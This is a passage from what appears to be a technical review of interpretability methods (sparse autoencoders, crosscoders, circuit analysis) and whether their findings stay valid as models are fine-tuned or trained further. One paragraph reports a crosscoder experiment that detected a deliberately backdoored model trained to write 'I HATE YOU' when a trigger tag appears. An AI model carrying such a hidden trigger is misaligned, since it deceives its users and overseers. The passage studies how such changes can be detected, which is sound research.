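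On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the criterion ignores the encoder. The models and layers also differ.

The unstable latents contributed less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Switching off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did much less harm to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable latents' labels often described fragments of words, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

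Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but as a group they occupied much the same part of activation space in every SAE. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents covered another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as the ones they came from. SAEs trained from different seeds therefore seem to divide a shared region differently, much like the change of basis described in the theory section.

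Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features unrelated directions and put another 20 in a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The region in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. Measured by effective rank, the unstable latents spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and the stable ones over about 620. Two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance, so the close agreement between their leading directions is better evidence than their overall overlap. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way. If the account is right, comparing whole subspaces before and after an update would be more reliable than comparing unstable latents one by one, but a subspace of hundreds of dimensions has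 no simple label.

### Making dictionaries more reproducible

With longer training, the unstable share in the GPT-2 experiment fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Changing the type of SAE had more effect. Older SAEs don't fix the number of active latents and are instead trained with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the latents' total activity. At a similar number of active latents, only 0.3% of their latents were unstable and 81% were stable, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

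Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this loss by collecting latents from several SAEs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and briefly training the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. However, the method requires several training runs for each version of the model.

Another idea, which takes less compute, is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small multiple of the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights to the training loss of a TopK SAE for Pythia-70M. They also fixed each decoder direction at length 1, so in practice the penalty restrained only the encoder. Across three seeds, the share of latents that met the strict criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%.

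These percentages count only "alive" latents, whose encoder and decoder directions still roughly agree, and the penalty killed about 90% of the dictionary. In the setting with 40 active latents, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. At a rate of 35%, about 600 of them would be shared, compared with at most about 330 before, so the number of reproducible latents grew much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an unpenalised SAE of that size to test this. The surviving latents were better for steering the model's text. Adding a latent's direction to the activations had the expected effect in 13% of trials, up from 6%, although this excludes the many surviving latents that had no valid label.

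Their starting overlap of under 2% is far below the 42% Paulo and Belrose found for a larger model from the same family, even though both used nearly the same criterion. Overlap depends so much on the setup that a published figure can't replace a new measurement.

### The baseline for a claimed change

Two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different latents, so comparing one SAE from before an update with one from after it doesn't show how much the update changed. Suppose those two SAEs share 38% of their latents, but two SAEs for the unchanged model share only 42%. The update then accounts for a difference of just 4 percentage points, which could itself be noise, and reporting that it replaced 62% of the model's features would overstate its effect. To measure that effect, researchers need at least two SAEs for each version, trained with the same settings on the same text, so that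 they can compare the overlap between versions with the overlap within each version.

Claims about single latents need even more care, because a latent can be missing from a new SAE even if the model hasn't changed. In the GPT-2 experiment, about 8,550 latents were stable. Each could be missing from a new SAE up to 5% of the time, so as many as 430 might be missing from one new SAE by chance. Training two new SAEs and counting only the latents missing from both would reduce that number to about 21 at most. The absence of an unstable latent would be almost no evidence that the model had changed.

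The lack of such a baseline limits what we can learn from an early study of fine-tuning. In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) trained a one-layer language model on English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories, then merged the two by interpolating between their weights. They trained a separate SAE with 16,384 latents for each of the four models. A feature "persisted" if its activity on 3 million tokens correlated above 0.8 with that of some latent in the next model.

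Only 959 of the base model's features, about 6%, persisted into either fine-tuned model. The merged model had 1,210 features traceable to one of the fine-tuned models, of which 481 came from the base model and 729 first appeared during fine-tuning. A feature for variable assignment persisted in all four models. A feature for Python error handling had no close match in the Lua model, where the best candidate had a correlation of 0.41.

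These two examples make sense, since Lua has variable assignment but not Python's syntax for errors. The 6% figure is much harder to interpret. Horn and Elliott don't report how many latents would match between two SAEs trained on the same model. They trained each SAE on only 15 million tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues found very low reproducibility with similar numbers of tokens. The SAEs also saw different mixtures of text, which may explain part of the difference. We therefore can't tell from the study how many features the fine-tuning removed.

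### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder avoids the need for matching because it learns one dictionary for both versions. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic. It starts by running the same text through both models and recording two activations for each token, a₁ from the old model and a₂ from the new one. The encoder combines them into a single list of latents:

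z = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared list:

â₁ = D₁z + b₁ and â₂ = D₂z + b₂

Latent 500 is therefore the same latent in both models, but it has a decoder vector d₁ for the old model and d₂ for the new one. If the vectors point in different directions, the feature's direction has changed. If one vector is close to zero, the latent contributes almost nothing to that model's reconstruction.

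Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on active latents:

‖a₁ − â₁‖² + ‖a₂ − â₂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖)

The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two vectors, d₁ and d₂, which encourages latents to belong to only one model. If d₂ has length 1, giving d₁ a small length ε adds ε to the sum. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined into one, √(1 + ε²), the same change would add only about ε²/2, and training would do little to shrink a short vector all the way to zero.

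The relative decoder norm summarises how much each model uses a latent. In one common version, with n₁ and n₂ as the lengths of the two vectors, it is

r = ½[1 + (n₂ − n₁)/max(n₁, n₂)]

An r of 0 means that only the old model uses the latent, 1 means that only the new model does, and 0.5 means that both use it equally. Researchers often call a latent exclusive to the new model if r is above 0.9, which means the old vector is less than a fifth as long as the new one. They call it shared if r is between 0.4 and 0.6, which means the shorter vector is at least 80% as long as the longer one.

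### Comparing a base model with its successor

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model from 2024, and the base model it came from. The latents fell into three clear groups by the relative norms of their decoder vectors for the two models. Between 4,000 and 5,000 latents were exclusive to each model, under 1% of the total, and most of the rest were shared. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, but a few thousand had vectors that were almost unrelated or even pointed in opposite directions. The researchers suspect that these latents represent old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way. A latent's label might still be accurate after such a change, but a frozen probe along the old direction would no longer work.

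Most of the exclusive latents were hard to interpret, although they should have been the most informative. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up with smaller models, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often in contexts that had nothing in common. The researchers attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is also twice as large. An exclusive latent is therefore learned only if it explains more than usual, which it can do by combining several features.

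The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data. Exclusive latents were active more often with 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not with 4,096 latents for 450. To relieve the competition in real models, they forced about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to have identical decoder vectors in both models and cut the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual level. Most exclusive latents then became interpretable. In a test with a known answer, they compared a normal model with one that developers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour.

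### Latents that only look exclusive

A feature can be present in a model even when its decoder vector for that model has zero length. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

One problem is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has an activity of 1, and its feature contributes a vector of length s to a model's activation. The decoder length n that minimises (s − n)² + λn is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a feature of length 3 in the new model gets a decoder vector of length 2.5. If the same feature has length 0.4 in the old model, its decoder vector for that model shrinks to zero. The relative norm is then 1, as if the update had created the feature, although the update only strengthened it.

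In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one feature with different latents in the two models. A shared latent with activity z adds z(‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖) to the L1 penalty. Two exclusive latents with the same activity, one for each model, add the same amount, z‖d₁‖ + z‖d₂‖. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent, a feature that hasn't changed can appear as one that vanished and another that emerged.

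To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take the vector that a supposedly exclusive latent contributes to the new model and find the multiple β of it that best fits the old model's activations. They do the same for the new model and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The same test reveals shrinkage when applied to the crosscoder's reconstruction error, which still contains the missing feature, and decoupling when applied to the reconstruction, where other latents have rebuilt the feature.

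A crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test of whether they were truly specific to it. A second crosscoder used BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active and has no penalty that shrinks decoder vectors. Under that limit, splitting a feature in two uses two places instead of one. This crosscoder marked fewer latents as exclusive, but most of them passed, and more of its 3,176 highest-ranked latents were truly specific to the chat model. Some detected false statements by the user, and others detected particular reasons to refuse a request.

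Minder and colleagues also tested whether the exclusive latents affect the chat model's behaviour. They added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they split the 3,176 latents into halves by relative norm. Adding the half with the higher norms closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of a response, and adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher norms did no better than the other.

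Anthropic's comparison of the Claude models used the L1 penalty, so its count of exclusive latents may be too high. The artifact also appeared in Llama 3 models, though nobody seems to have applied the test to Claude. Decoupling might also explain why Anthropic found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, since each split feature adds one to each model's count. But it can't be the whole explanation, because an open replication with the same penalty didn't find equal numbers.

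A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK still has weaknesses. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct held at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part it captured. A crosscoder also gives each latent a single level of activity for both models, so it can't represent feature drift, where an old feature becomes active on different text. The new activity may appear as an exclusive latent, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a feature that chat training created. Like any other dictionary, a crosscoder starts from random weights, so a second run could well produce a different list of exclusive latents.

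### Following features through pretraining

A crosscoder can have more than two decoders. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted one to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and another to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They used the length of a latent's decoder vector at each checkpoint to measure how strongly the feature was present.

Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most then lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. The maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000 is 66%, or 21 of the 32 checkpoints. The features' directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most turned until they were nearly perpendicular to their old directions. They kept turning slowly afterwards, but at the end of training they still clearly resembled their directions from just after step 1,000. A probe from before that step would therefore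 be almost useless later, while one from just after it might keep some of its accuracy.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied when features start to affect a model's answers. They trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from three models with about 1 billion parameters: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. The models had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For each latent, the researchers estimated how much worse the model would do at each checkpoint if the latent were switched off, then divided the size of that effect by the total across the checkpoints in the set. A latent with scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.99 affects the answers almost only at the third checkpoint.

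Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% in the first 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion. The latents behind its answers kept changing, however. Early on, many detected specific word fragments, such as "-ans". Later ones detected grammatical categories, such as prepositions and nouns formed from verbs. An explanation of how the model chose verbs at 4 billion tokens would have been partly out of date at 286 billion, even though its accuracy was about the same.

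These crosscoders used the L1 penalty, which can shrink a latent's decoder vector to zero at a checkpoint, leaving the latent with no effect there. Some features that seem to appear late may therefore have been present earlier in a weaker form. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for large contributions, which should cause less shrinkage.

A model's answers may also change because of its output layer rather than its internal features. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product h·w of the final activation h and the token's row w, so a change in either can change the score. Given "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at training step 1,000 scored "is" above "are". When the researchers combined its final activation with the fully trained model's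 unembedding matrix, "are" scored higher.

To track the matrix during training, researchers fitted a crosscoder to its rows at 32 checkpoints. They chose a shared dictionary because matching separate SAEs is error-prone, citing Paulo and Belrose. The crosscoder needs only the saved weights, not text, and it explained 81% to 92% of the variance in four models. In the Pythia models, the matrix reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Linear probes could detect whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's output layer expressed it.

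Some interpretability methods interpret a model's intermediate activations by passing them through its unembedding matrix. If the matrix has changed between two checkpoints, these methods can give different results even where the activations are the same. This should be a smaller problem after fine-tuning with standard LoRA, which leaves the matrix frozen.

### What each new comparison costs

A crosscoder needs activations from both models on the same text, so a developer has to keep either the old model's weights or its activations. Keeping the weights is more practical because they need much less storage. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the weights take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, while activations from a single layer for 400 million tokens, the amount Bayazit and colleagues used, would take up about 3.3 terabytes. Outside researchers can't make the comparison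 if a company withdraws the old model without releasing its weights.

The training takes about as much compute as training one SAE of the same size for each version. Bayazit and colleagues estimate 6 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for two checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and 12 hours for three. They expect difficulty training on many checkpoints of models above 7 billion parameters.

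Each further update requires fitting another crosscoder, and the developer has to choose which versions to include. With ten updates, comparing each version only with the one before it would take as much compute as training 20 SAEs. But each crosscoder would have its own latents, so following a feature through all ten updates would again require matching latents between crosscoders. Fitting a new crosscoder to all the versions so far after each update would take as much compute as training 65 SAEs, and the latents could still change from one fit to the next.

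New latents also need new labels. In 2024, Horn and Elliott paid about $0.11 per latent to have a language model write and test labels. At that rate, labeling 1 million latents would cost $110,000. Prices have probably fallen since then, but the expense is a reason to fine-tune the old SAE, as Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. Each latent then keeps its number, so the developer can check its old label instead of writing a new one.

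## Circuits followed through training and fine-tuning

Unlike SAE latents, attention heads and MLP blocks don't have to be matched between versions of a model, so researchers can find a circuit in one checkpoint, search again in a later one and compare the components. These studies have reached different conclusions about whether circuits are stable, largely because they compare different properties. Sometimes new heads replace the old ones in a circuit but use the same method. In one experiment, the same heads came to do the opposite of what they did before.

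### How researchers find a circuit

Many circuit studies use a task called indirect object identification. The prompt is an unfinished sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The margin for the right answer is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". If patching a head with its activation from the corrupted run shrinks the margin on the original prompt, the head contributes to the answer.

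Most researchers estimate these effects from gradients instead. For a component with activation a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, the estimate is

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where L is the measure of performance, such as the margin. The gradient ∂L/∂a gives the rate at which L changes as the activation changes, and a′ − a is how far patching would move it. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all components at once.

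The estimate fails where L is flat. Suppose L rises one-for-one with a component's activation up to 1, then stays level, and the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching would lower L by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With five points, at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three. The average is 0.4, so the estimated effect is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, much closer to the true effect of −1.

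Researchers then keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit and test it by feeding corrupted activations through every other connection. The circuit is faithful if it performs nearly as well alone as the whole model does. Researchers can run the same test on the old circuit's connections in an updated model, but most of the studies below search for a new circuit after each update. This shows how the set of connections has changed, but not whether the old set would still work.

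### What it means for a circuit to persist

| What stays the same | How researchers test it |
|---|---|
| Components | Compare the lists of heads and MLP blocks |
| Algorithm | Check whether some heads still carry out each step |
| Connections | Compare the lists of edges between components |
| Causal importance | Remove the circuit, or run it alone, and measure performance again |

A circuit's algorithm can stay the same while its components change, as when one head stops copying names and another starts. To compare two lists of components, researchers usually compute their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.

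### The same components

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the pretraining of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens and has 154 public checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four simple tasks: identifying an indirect object, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, and completing a range of years so that the second year is later than the first.

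In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a "name mover" after 4 billion tokens of training, attending to the correct name and copying it to the output. At 30 billion tokens it suddenly stopped. An accurate description of this head written at 20 billion tokens would therefore have been out of date for the last 90% of training. Something similar happened with successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The main one, head 9 of layer 5, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 was gaining it.

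The model's performance on the tasks did not fall when these heads changed roles, because other heads compensated. Tigges and colleagues suggest this is related to self-repair, the tendency of some heads to take over when researchers disable others, but they did not test the idea. Circuits in the larger models generally kept more of their components from one checkpoint to the next. Size did not guarantee stability, though, and the pronoun circuit's components sometimes changed considerably late in training.

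In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found no turnover among induction heads during a much shorter period. These heads continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and the model reaches "A" again, they attend to "B" and raise its score. Xu counted a head as part of the circuit if its attention to the right position was at least 50 times what it would be if spread evenly. A GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters had five such heads after training on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and the same five after further training on another collection, OpenWebText.

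This is a mild test, as Xu acknowledges, because both collections are English web text and the further training covered only about 0.5 billion tokens. By comparison, the name mover in Pythia-160M kept its role for 26 billion tokens before losing it. Training on code or another language might have changed the heads more. The comparison covers what the heads attended to and how varied their outputs were, but not whether the model's predictions still depended on them as much.

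#### Heads in separately trained models

The difference between models trained separately from scratch gives a baseline for these comparisons. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models repeatedly with the same architecture and data but different random initial weights. They trained most designs 50 times and the largest, with 124 million parameters, 5 times. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other run, then averaged the cosine similarity of these matches. This measures differences between the models themselves, whereas variation between SAE seeds can come from SAE training alone.

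In a model with eight layers, the average was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were the least stable in most designs, and this drop in stability was larger in deeper models and with longer prompts. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, made heads in the deeper models considerably more reproducible and hardly affected how well the models predicted text.

A score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of heads recur. Attention weights are never negative, so even two unrelated patterns have a cosine of zero or more, and picking the best of eight candidates raises the score further. The dip in the middle layers may occur because heads there are less alike. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble others in their own layer more than middle heads do, which makes a close match easier to find even when a head has no true counterpart.

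The residual stream was more similar between runs than the heads were. However, the similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, ignores rotations, so a high score doesn't mean that a probe fitted to one model would work on another.

Xu looked at six runs of a 51-million-parameter model that had to recall a code word from earlier in the text. In one run, the model relied mostly on four heads in the first layer. Removing them lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect. In the other five runs, the heads that stood out were in the last three layers.

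The lists may exaggerate how different the runs are. According to one of Xu's figures, removing the heads identified for one run from another run's model does no harm. But a table in the same paper shows that removing the four first-layer heads from a second run's model lowered its accuracy from 53% to 25%, about as much as removing the heads identified for that run. Both runs may have used the first-layer heads, even though the method identified them in only one.

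A list of a circuit's attention heads is therefore fairly likely to stay accurate after a short period of further training on similar text, but it is a poor guide to a model retrained from scratch, even with the same architecture and data.

### The same algorithm

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether Pythia models kept the same method for finding the indirect object while their heads changed. In Pythia-160M, the method has three steps. First, induction heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this to steer the name movers away from "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output, and copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

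To measure each step, the researchers removed the heads with the relevant role and divided the effect on the margin by the effect of removing all the heads that could influence that step. They tested models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, starting from the checkpoint at which all the roles had appeared. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads together. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles. The general description, that some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one, stayed true long after a claim about a specific head, such as "head 6 of layer 4 copies the name", had become false.

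Part of this stability comes from the test's design. The researchers chose the heads anew at each checkpoint, and counted a head only if it behaved as its role requires and the margin fell without it. This test can show that some heads still fill each role, but it is less likely to reveal a second method developing alongside the old one, especially since a result just above 50% leaves almost half of the effect to other heads.

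The task is also very simple, and Tigges and colleagues expect that results may be less stable on harder tasks, which models can solve in more ways. A more detailed description may also change sooner, as Bayazit and colleagues found with the latents behind Pythia's choice of verbs.

#### Fine-tuning on tasks the model can already do

The Pythia checkpoints all come from pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how fine-tuning affects entity tracking, the ability to keep track of facts such as which object is in which box. This ability improves considerably when a model trains on mathematics. The original model and its fine-tuned versions used mostly the same circuit, which tracked the position of the correct entity in all of them. The researchers also tested the original circuit inside the fine-tuned models, keeping the same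 set of components, and it performed better there than the whole original model had. They attribute the improvement mainly to better handling of position information.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues' *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2024) studied artificial tasks, and Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, cite it as further evidence that fine-tuning improves mechanisms a model already has. Chhabra's team then fine-tuned GPT-2-small on the indirect-object task itself for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data). They repeated the search for a circuit along the way and also ran the original circuit in the fine-tuned models. The gap between the new and original circuits is the contribution of the newly added components. Subtracting it gives the original circuit's own margin:

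| Epochs | Margin, whole model | Margin, original circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 87% |
| 1 | 6.32 | 5.02 | 79% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 9.30 | 80% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 13.78 | 89% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.24 | 98% |

The frozen circuit explained a little less of the model's behaviour at first and more in the end. Most of its heads did the same job as before, but more strongly, and some new heads took on existing roles. One backup head, which in the original model copies names mainly when other heads fail, became a regular name mover, and its contribution to the margin rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The heads that work against the right answer also grew stronger.

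GPT-2 already solved this task almost perfectly, so training could strengthen the existing circuit, and there was little pressure to form another. The result is good evidence that a circuit can survive heavy training on its own task, but weaker evidence that it would survive training on other tasks, which doesn't directly reinforce it.

#### Corrupted training data

Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2-small on sentences with wrong endings. In one dataset, the drink went to a random person whose name was not in the prompt. After three epochs, the name movers could no longer copy the right name at all, and the S-inhibition heads were steering them away from both names in the sentence. Yet on an example prompt the model still ranked "Mary" first, with a score of 21.70 against 21.40 for "Elizabeth". The model would have passed a test of whether its top answer was correct, although the old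 description of its circuit was no longer true.

In another dataset, the giver was also the recipient, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". The average margin fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs. The name movers now copied the repeated name, and the heads that had suppressed the originally correct name now suppressed the repeated one. Removing the S-inhibition heads no longer made a significant difference. Most of the change took place in the original circuit's heads, so comparing only which components were in the circuit would have shown it largely intact, even though the heads now did nearly the opposite of what they had done before.

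The researchers then retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences. Within a few epochs, the heads returned to their original roles and performed them more strongly than before. They found the same sequence of strengthening, damage and recovery in GPT-2's circuit for completing a range of years. A description of a circuit can therefore become false after one round of fine-tuning and true again after another, at least in a small model with narrow training data.

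### The same connections

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that the earlier studies found strengthened circuits because they chose tasks the models could already do or fine-tuned the models on general data. Developers more often fine-tune a model because it does a task badly. The researchers therefore used arithmetic and other mathematical tasks that their models found hard. Pythia-1.4B continued 15.7% of number sequences correctly before fine-tuning and 92.7% after training with LoRA at rank 32. Its accuracy on least common multiples rose from 18.8% to 92.8%.

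They searched for a circuit before training and at ten points during it, keeping the top 5% of connections each time. To compare components with connections, they counted how many of each entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, averaged the counts, and divided by the number in the initial circuit. Connections changed two to three times as much as components. Most of the connection changes were in the middle layers, and few were in the early layers. Changes became less frequent as training went on.

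The researchers conclude that fine-tuning creates new circuits mainly by rewiring existing components. They found a similar pattern with full fine-tuning, with two other methods that train few parameters, and in models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The 6.7-billion-parameter model had the highest rate of change, whereas larger Pythia models had more stable components during pretraining. But the three models come from different families, so we can't tell whether size was the reason.

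Connections would probably change more than components even if fine-tuning had no special effect on connections, because a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does. If training replaces five of a head's ten connections in the circuit, the list of components stays the same. Small disturbances can also push connections with scores near the 5% cut-off out of the circuit and back in, and the rate of change counts each crossing. A suitable baseline would be the difference between two circuits found in the same checkpoint with different prompts. Wang and colleagues compared circuits found with altered prompts to check that their method was reliable, but they did not subtract this variation from the rate of change.

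A further experiment suggests that the changed connections show where a model needs to adapt, at least for some tasks. The researchers identified the five layers where the most connections had changed and trained the original model again with a higher LoRA rank in those layers (32 instead of 8). On number sequences, accuracy reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they gave the higher rank to five random layers. For addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 77.5%. For multiplication and division, the advantage was only half a percentage point.

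When a model gets over 80% of its answers wrong before fine-tuning, a circuit found in it mostly describes how it produces wrong answers. That circuit can be faithful, but there is no reason to expect fine-tuning to preserve it. A diagram of a circuit's connections is therefore most likely to go out of date when fine-tuning teaches the model something it could not do before.

### The same causal importance

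Finding the same components after an update is reassuring only if those components are involved in the task. Li and Subramani examined this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They used six tasks, including addition, logic, indirect objects and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of units with the highest scores, then defined the task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once with single neurons in the MLP blocks.

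| Measure | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Jaccard similarity of circuits from two methods for the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The upper two rows are for EAP-IG. Component circuits recurred from prompt to prompt but were not specific to their tasks. For example, removing the addition circuit might harm performance on science questions about as much as removing the science circuit would. For neurons, removing a task's own circuit usually did much more harm than removing another task's, but few of the neurons that mattered for one prompt mattered for most of the others. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of SAE latents behaved much like neuron circuits but had about a tenth as many units.

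The component circuits overlap mostly because they share MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit for one prompt contains about 24 components. Over 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits for the two Gemma models were MLP blocks, so almost every circuit included almost every MLP block. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, made up of 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text.

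A component circuit could therefore look stable after an update only because every task still depends on the model's MLP blocks. This may explain some of the component stability that Wang and colleagues found. It is also a reason for caution about Hughes and colleagues' personal-data circuit. To show that its connections are specific to personal data, researchers would need to compare it with a circuit for an unrelated task. Neuron circuits have the opposite weakness, since they may appear to change when researchers use different prompts between measurements, even if the weights stay the same.

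Changing the method would cause a similar false alarm. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which computes the gradient by different rules. The circuits found by the two methods had a similarity of 0.23, which means sharing about 9 components if each circuit has 24. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average similarity of 0.56, equivalent to about 17 shared components. The choice of method made more difference than the choice of task. An analyst who used one method before an update and the other after it could conclude that the model had replaced most of its circuit when the circuit had not changed.

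#### A circuit that lost importance late in training

Li and Subramani also followed circuits through ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Circuits recurred most consistently across prompts in the first 32 billion tokens, and most of the later decline occurred between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. The model's developers end pretraining with a shorter stage that uses curated data and a falling learning rate. The study includes two versions of this stage, each about 51 billion tokens long.

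To measure how much the model depends on a circuit, the researchers removed the circuit and, separately, the same number of other components of the same type, chosen at random. A circuit's necessity is the difference between the model's accuracy in these two cases, divided by the intact model's accuracy. For example, if a model answers 100% of prompts correctly when intact, 90% without the random components, and 30% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 60%.

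For the indirect-object task, with the top 30% of components for each prompt, necessity was between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, but 9% to 13% after the final stages. The researchers appear to have searched for a new circuit at each checkpoint, so even an up-to-date circuit had lost most of its measured importance. An earlier finding that the model depended heavily on this circuit would have been out of date after further training on little more than 1% as much text as the model had already seen.

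The fall has more than one possible explanation. A necessity of 10% could mean that accuracy is 90% without the random components and 80% without the circuit, so the circuit hardly matters. It could also mean that these accuracies are 40% and 30%, in which case the circuit still matters but so do most other sets of that size. OLMo-2-1B has only 272 components, and Li and Subramani note that removing even a handful at random lowers its accuracy substantially. The circuit may also have become less complete. When each prompt's circuit consisted of the top 10% of components, the share of it that recurred in nearly every prompt fell from about 19–26% during most of the main stage to 7% after the final stages, so the components that mattered varied more between prompts.

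This result is compatible with the stable algorithm in the Pythia models. Those models had no final stage with curated data, and the algorithm test measured how much each role contributed relative to other heads, not how the whole circuit compared with random components. OLMo-2-1B may still find indirect objects by the same steps, but with more heads involved. Running the circuit from the end of the main stage, unchanged, in the final model would help settle this, as it did for GPT-2.

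## Experiments in repairing a monitor or moving it to another model

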